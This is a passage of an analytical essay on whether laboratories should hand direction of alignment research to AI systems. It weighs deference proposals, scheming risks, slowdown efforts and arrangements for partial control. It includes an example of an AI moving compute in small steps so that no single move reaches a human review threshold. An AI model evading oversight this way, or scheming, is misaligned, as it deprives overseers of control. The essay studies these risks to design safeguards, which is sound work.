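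Bentham's Bulldog would say that this is backwards, since human error does the most harm in moral choices. The objection has force, because the decisions in which people have the best claim to a say are also ones they could get disastrously wrong. Human direction of these decisions may be very valuable for its own sake, but it may also mean giving up much better decisions. The essay favours having AI systems follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise a compromise among the views that people would reach after reflection. Someone who values self-government would object that people would not have to do the reflecting themselves.

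Value-laden decisions are also hard to separate from the rest of the research. Anyone who builds an honesty test has to decide whether a tactful omission counts as a lie. An AI that builds a thousand such tests makes thousands of small decisions about what honesty is, and developers who train models to pass those tests are aligning the models to the AI's decisions. If people wanted to hand over the research but keep the value-laden decisions, they would have to find those decisions among all the others.

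### Understanding the results

Some of the appeal of the human-directed history may come from a different good, which is that people understand what they have made. That understanding is separate from choosing the research questions. A physics student can understand relativity without having chosen any of Einstein's questions, and a minister can decide to fund fusion research without understanding plasma.

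Suppose that in the AI-directed history the AI explains every result clearly, and schoolchildren learn how artificial minds work much as they now learn about cells. Suppose also that in the human-directed history people pick each topic from a menu and get back a verdict of safe or unsafe, with reasoning that none of them can follow. Many people would prefer the AI-directed history, even though the research and the safety are still the same in both. This suggests that understanding matters more to them than choosing. Understanding is useful because it helps people notice mistakes, but people also want to know how stars form, which is of no use to most of them. It would be odd for them to care less about how the systems they depend on work.

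Some understanding of research is closely tied to choosing projects. A lead who has compared forty projects knows why the team picked one and what it gave up by doing so. Someone who only reads the results doesn't know this unless the AI also explains why it rejected the other projects. Even then, the reader may learn less than someone who has made such choices and sometimes chosen wrong.

If the research comes to depend on concepts that no human can grasp, people will stop understanding it no matter who directs it. They might avoid this by keeping to questions they can follow and accepting slower progress, but that is a choice about research direction. Once they have handed that choice to an AI, they can only hope it values their understanding as much as they do.

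## The cost of keeping direction, and ways to cede part of it

People may gain something by directing alignment research themselves, but doing so takes time. If AI could choose projects twenty times as fast, a laboratory that waits for its staff to choose them may finish its safety work too late to use it.

### Ceding in a hurry

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Greenblatt and Stastny, makes the strongest practical case for ceding direction. Besides directing research, the AIs would do virtually all the work of building better successors, handle outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. As AI improves, a developer that keeps people in every decision will find it harder to compete. Outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned AI or a terrorist's bioweapon, could also arise before the research is finished.

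Greenblatt and Stastny think full deference is probably the best strategy for a developer that is in a rush and can't get more time. They state this without arguing for it, and they add that rushed deference carries "huge risks" and that more time would be much better. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that ceding direction loses a great deal.

Their case doesn't need the first premise as it stands, because they aim for AIs whose judgement is only about as good as that of top human experts. Such AIs could still be worth ceding direction to, because they might run more than 30 times as fast as people.

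Greenblatt and Stastny argue that AIs with the judgement of any of several well-known safety researchers would probably be good enough, even though those researchers disagree enormously with one another. Mistakes within that range of views might make the work five times slower without ruining it. They add that human-led research has the same problem.

Greenblatt and Stastny set two main conditions. The AIs must not be scheming, which they mostly treat as a separate problem. The AIs must also be competent and make a real effort on work that nobody can check, such as deciding on an overall strategy for AI risk, and sustain this through the equivalent of years of research. On the current course, Greenblatt and Stastny expect slightly more of the risk to come from AIs that lack good judgement or competence than from schemers. For a careful developer with months to spare, they think most of the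 remaining risk would come from scheming.

### The basin of good deference

They don't require the first AIs to be perfect, because those AIs would work on improving their successors. They describe AIs as being in the "basin of good deference" if the AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to make each new generation more so while avoiding catastrophe.

A small difference in the first AI's judgement could determine whether later AIs have fewer flaws or more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new AI inherits its predecessor's flaws of judgement and picks up ten more in training. The predecessor then tries to remove them. An AI with fewer than five flaws removes 80% of its successor's, while an AI with five or more removes only 20%. If the first AI has four flaws, its successor ends up with about three, and later generations settle at 2.5. If the first AI has six, its successor ends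 up with about thirteen, and the number climbs towards forty in later generations.

Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but they don't know how it works or how hard it is to reach. One limit is that an AI will only remove flaws it recognises, so the AI that overvalues project C might teach its successors to do the same and count this as an improvement.

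Staying in the basin also takes research beyond what is needed to make AI more capable. The extra effort could be negligible or ten times what is spent on capability. The AIs would therefore need a lead over less careful rivals, though they might be able to lengthen it, for example by negotiating with foreign adversaries.

Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively put the chance that the AIs manage the risks at ">90%?", given a good start and a lead of about a month. This estimate doesn't include the chance of getting a good start, which rushing reduces. If a rushed developer had a 50% chance of a good start and a 90% chance of success after that, and every bad start ended in failure, the overall chance of success would be 45%. Greenblatt and Stastny expect tests of the AIs' judgement to be "a huge mess" if a developer has only a few months, because designing the tests takes taste and human labour,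 and AI can't speed up that work much until it is nearly ready for deference.

Full deference is still meant to leave long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how Earth should be governed, to people. The AIs would remain corrigible to some human-run group. But they would face questions of value well before those decisions arise, such as how much persuasion is acceptable when they lobby a government.

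### Why defer to weaker AIs

Greenblatt and Stastny would defer only to AIs slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy. They think more capable AIs are more likely to scheme and harder to align. They also think people would have a better chance of recovering if a weaker AI turned out to be scheming, though they don't place much hope in recovery.

A more capable AI would shorten the research, but not the months people must first spend making deference safe. Suppose that preparation takes three months and the remaining research would take people 20. An AI 20 times as fast as people would finish the research in a month, and one 500 times as fast would finish it in about a day. Deferring to the faster AI would cut the total from four months to about three. It would save more time if more research remained, but the weaker AI could also study whether to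 hand over to a stronger one.

The minimum capability an AI needs for deference may be dangerously high. Good research judgement may require learning from very little data as efficiently as top experts do. An AI with that ability could train on far more data than any person ever sees and quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that deference doesn't require this ability, but they aren't confident.

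They also worry that developers will put off deferring to AI while continuing to build more capable systems, because handing over decisions sounds more frightening than training a better model. People could then be nominally in charge of systems that are much harder to align than the ones the developers were afraid to defer to.

### When more supervised research adds little

Safety researchers have also proposed an argument for ceding direction that doesn't depend on time pressure. A developer could have AI agents investigate, under human supervision, whether to hand over to a particular AI. The agents might imitate the developer's safety researchers and do the equivalent of several years of their work. People would read samples of the agents' logs to check, for instance, whether the agents had considered a given objection. A separate team would plant errors to test whether this checking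 worked. If the agents recommended handing over, and further work was unlikely to change their recommendation, continued human supervision would add little.

Suppose another month of supervised research has a 2% chance of showing that the hand-over would be a mistake, and avoiding that mistake is worth 50 units. The month of research is then worth 1 unit in expectation. If a month's delay loses 3 units, the developer should hand over direction now.

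The 2% is the weak point, because research can stop changing its conclusion either when there is nothing left to find or when the researchers can't find what is there. Agents with a shared blind spot could agree for years. The developer therefore also needs evidence that the research would have exposed a bad AI, and the planted errors provide this only for the kinds of error that the team thought to plant.

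The argument is right to use human supervision as it really is for comparison. Supervisors leak secrets, make mistakes and get tired of false alarms. If they are merely approving thousands of tasks a day, removing them may lose very little.

### Slowing AI down instead

If the case for ceding direction to AI depends on time pressure, one response is to remove that pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to the petition text quoted by Fortune (2026), the world currently lacks these tools. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not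 an immediate slowdown.

Others went further in September. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but that current models are an excellent source of evidence. He also thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

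More time would weaken the case for ceding direction. The research lead could keep a working veto if proposals came slowly enough for her to follow, and she could gather better evidence about the AI's priorities. But a slowdown wouldn't by itself improve her research taste, and a team too attached to interpretability could spend the extra year on more of it.

Specific proposals might also gain less time than this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposal for a 60-to-90-day waiting period in which developers couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Lifland's modelling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The estimate is very uncertain, and Amodei wants other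 measures too.

As quoted, the rule restricts only work on capabilities. A laboratory could presumably let its alignment researchers use the new model during the waiting period to give them a head start. But it would have to decide which research counts as safety work, and some methods for making a model follow instructions also make it more capable.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That reason counts much less against a pause that other countries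 also join.

No laboratory can arrange such a slowdown alone. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of several leading laboratories backed Amodei's first essay, but that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

Like supporters of a slowdown, Greenblatt and Stastny would rather buy time than cede direction in a rush. The two sides disagree mainly about what to prepare for. A laboratory that relied on a slowdown and didn't get one might have to cede direction suddenly, with no tests ready. Preparing to cede it would reduce that danger, but might also make ceding it more tempting. Keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee caution either. Greenblatt and Stastny warn that a company's leaders might overrule an AI that advised them to slow down.

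### Investing in human judgement

A laboratory can also reduce the delay by getting more people who choose research directions well. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) argues that alignment research mainly lacks people who can turn a vague concern into a precise question and decide which directions matter. For example, someone has to define deception clearly enough that a test measures the right thing. Africa thinks AI will soon do almost all well-specified work, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model. AI can suggest twenty ways of making a concern precise, but people still have to judge which one captures what matters. Africa expects AI to make the work of framing questions and choosing directions perhaps twice as productive, without replacing human judgement before about September 2027.

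Africa therefore argues that funders should stop paying people to carry out experiments and instead invest heavily in researchers with good taste. Africa has low confidence in the advice to hire many such researchers. There is little evidence about AI's ability to formalise concerns, and AI might acquire taste quite suddenly. Africa also wrote this in March 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which Axios credits with major gains in science and coding. Those gains may not extend to taste, since stronger models hadn't scored better on TASTE by July.

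The same facts support both Africa's advice and the case for ceding direction. Suppose people take 10 days to choose a project and 90 days to carry it out, and AI makes the second part 20 times as fast. The project now takes 14.5 days, and more than two-thirds of that is spent choosing. Each person who chooses well becomes far more valuable, because that person can direct about seven times as many projects. But an AI that also chose 20 times as fast would finish in 5 days, so keeping the human choice makes each project take nearly three times as long.

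Hiring a second lead would let the laboratory run two projects at once, if it had the computing power. Neither project would finish sooner, though, which matters when each project depends on the results of the last. Good research leads also take years to develop, so this option helps most if laboratories start developing them before the rush begins.

### Ceding part of the choice

A laboratory can give an AI partial control over the direction of its research. Suppose the team uses nearly all its computing power for interpretability, and the AI proposes moving half of it to honesty tests. The team could give the AI some of the choice in at least four ways.

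People could defer to the AI task by task. They would decide how much computing power to keep for interpretability, while the AI would choose which honesty tests to run, because the results of those choices arrive within weeks. The third premise would then matter less, since people would need good grounds for trusting the AI only on the kinds of choice they hand over. But the work would slow down whenever it reached a choice people had kept for themselves.

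Greenblatt and Stastny expect people to defer to AIs on some tasks well before they defer fully, and suggest that people could handle strategy until AIs are good enough at it. But they doubt that reserving the highest-level decisions for people would make it much safer to hand over the rest. If the lead sets the split using the AI's account of what each programme has found, the AI's judgement still affects her decision.

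The team could instead let the AI propose everything and keep a veto for itself. If the lead thinks the move to honesty tests would end an important interpretability project, she can block the move before any work is lost. This arrangement depends less on the fourth premise, that people could undo a bad choice. If she takes two days to decide, the processors keep running under the old split in the meantime. That loss is small if such proposals come once a month and large if they come every day.

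She could save time by reviewing only large moves, such as those involving more than 10% of the computing power. But the AI could then move half the power in ten steps of 5% without her seeing any of them, and it might do this without intending to avoid her. The 10% threshold should therefore apply to the total moved since her last review.

Another option is to reserve a share of computing power for projects that people choose. The AI might direct 80%, including the new honesty tests, while people spend the other 20% on interpretability work they think it undervalues. This makes the second premise less critical, because those projects still get computing power even if the AI's priorities are misaligned. The reserve also keeps people in practice at directing research, adds variety to the projects, and lets the team compare its choices with the AI's.

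Reserving 20% of computing power for projects that people choose reduces output less than it may seem. If the AI's choices produce twice as much per unit of computing power as people's do, the mixed arrangement produces 1.8 units of results for every 2 that the AI would produce alone, a loss of 10%. If they produce ten times as much, the loss is 18%. However good the AI becomes, the loss never exceeds 20%, assuming that results grow in proportion to computing power and the human projects do no harm.

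Finally, people could set the questions and leave the methods to the AI. For example, the team would ask whether newer models report honestly on their own work, and decide what would count as an answer and how much computing power to use. The AI would design the tests. This division of labour is close to the one Chen and colleagues suggest, and it fits Africa's view of what people still do best. The second and fifth premises become less critical, because people still choose the priorities and keep most of whatever value there is in choosing. The first premise can also be weaker, since the AI needs to be better only at methods, where the evidence for its skill is strongest.

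This arrangement may be the slowest when agents finish quickly, because they have to wait for the next question. It also leaves the AI to make the value judgements hidden in the methods. The team could look for these judgements in a sample of tests before using the results to train a model.

| Arrangement | What people keep | Premise that becomes less critical | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference task by task | Choices whose results are slow or hard to judge | Third: good grounds for trust | Delays when work reaches a choice people have kept |
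| Human veto | The power to stop a move before it takes effect | Fourth: bad choices can be undone | Review time for each proposal |
| Reserved computing power | Projects the AI would neglect, and practice in choosing | Second: the AI has priorities people endorse | At most the reserved share of output |
| AI methods, human questions | Priorities and the definition of success | Second and fifth; the first applies only to methods | Agents wait for new questions |

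The team can combine these arrangements. It might set the questions, let the AI choose the methods, and keep a fifth of its computing power in reserve for its own projects. As agents get faster, the arrangements that make them wait for people hold up more work, while the reserve never takes more than its fixed share. A laboratory under pressure would therefore find the reserve easiest to keep. But the reserve doesn't prevent the AI from using the other 80% badly. If one of the AI's projects could do serious harm, the team still needs someone who can stop it, and has to accept the delay while that person decides.
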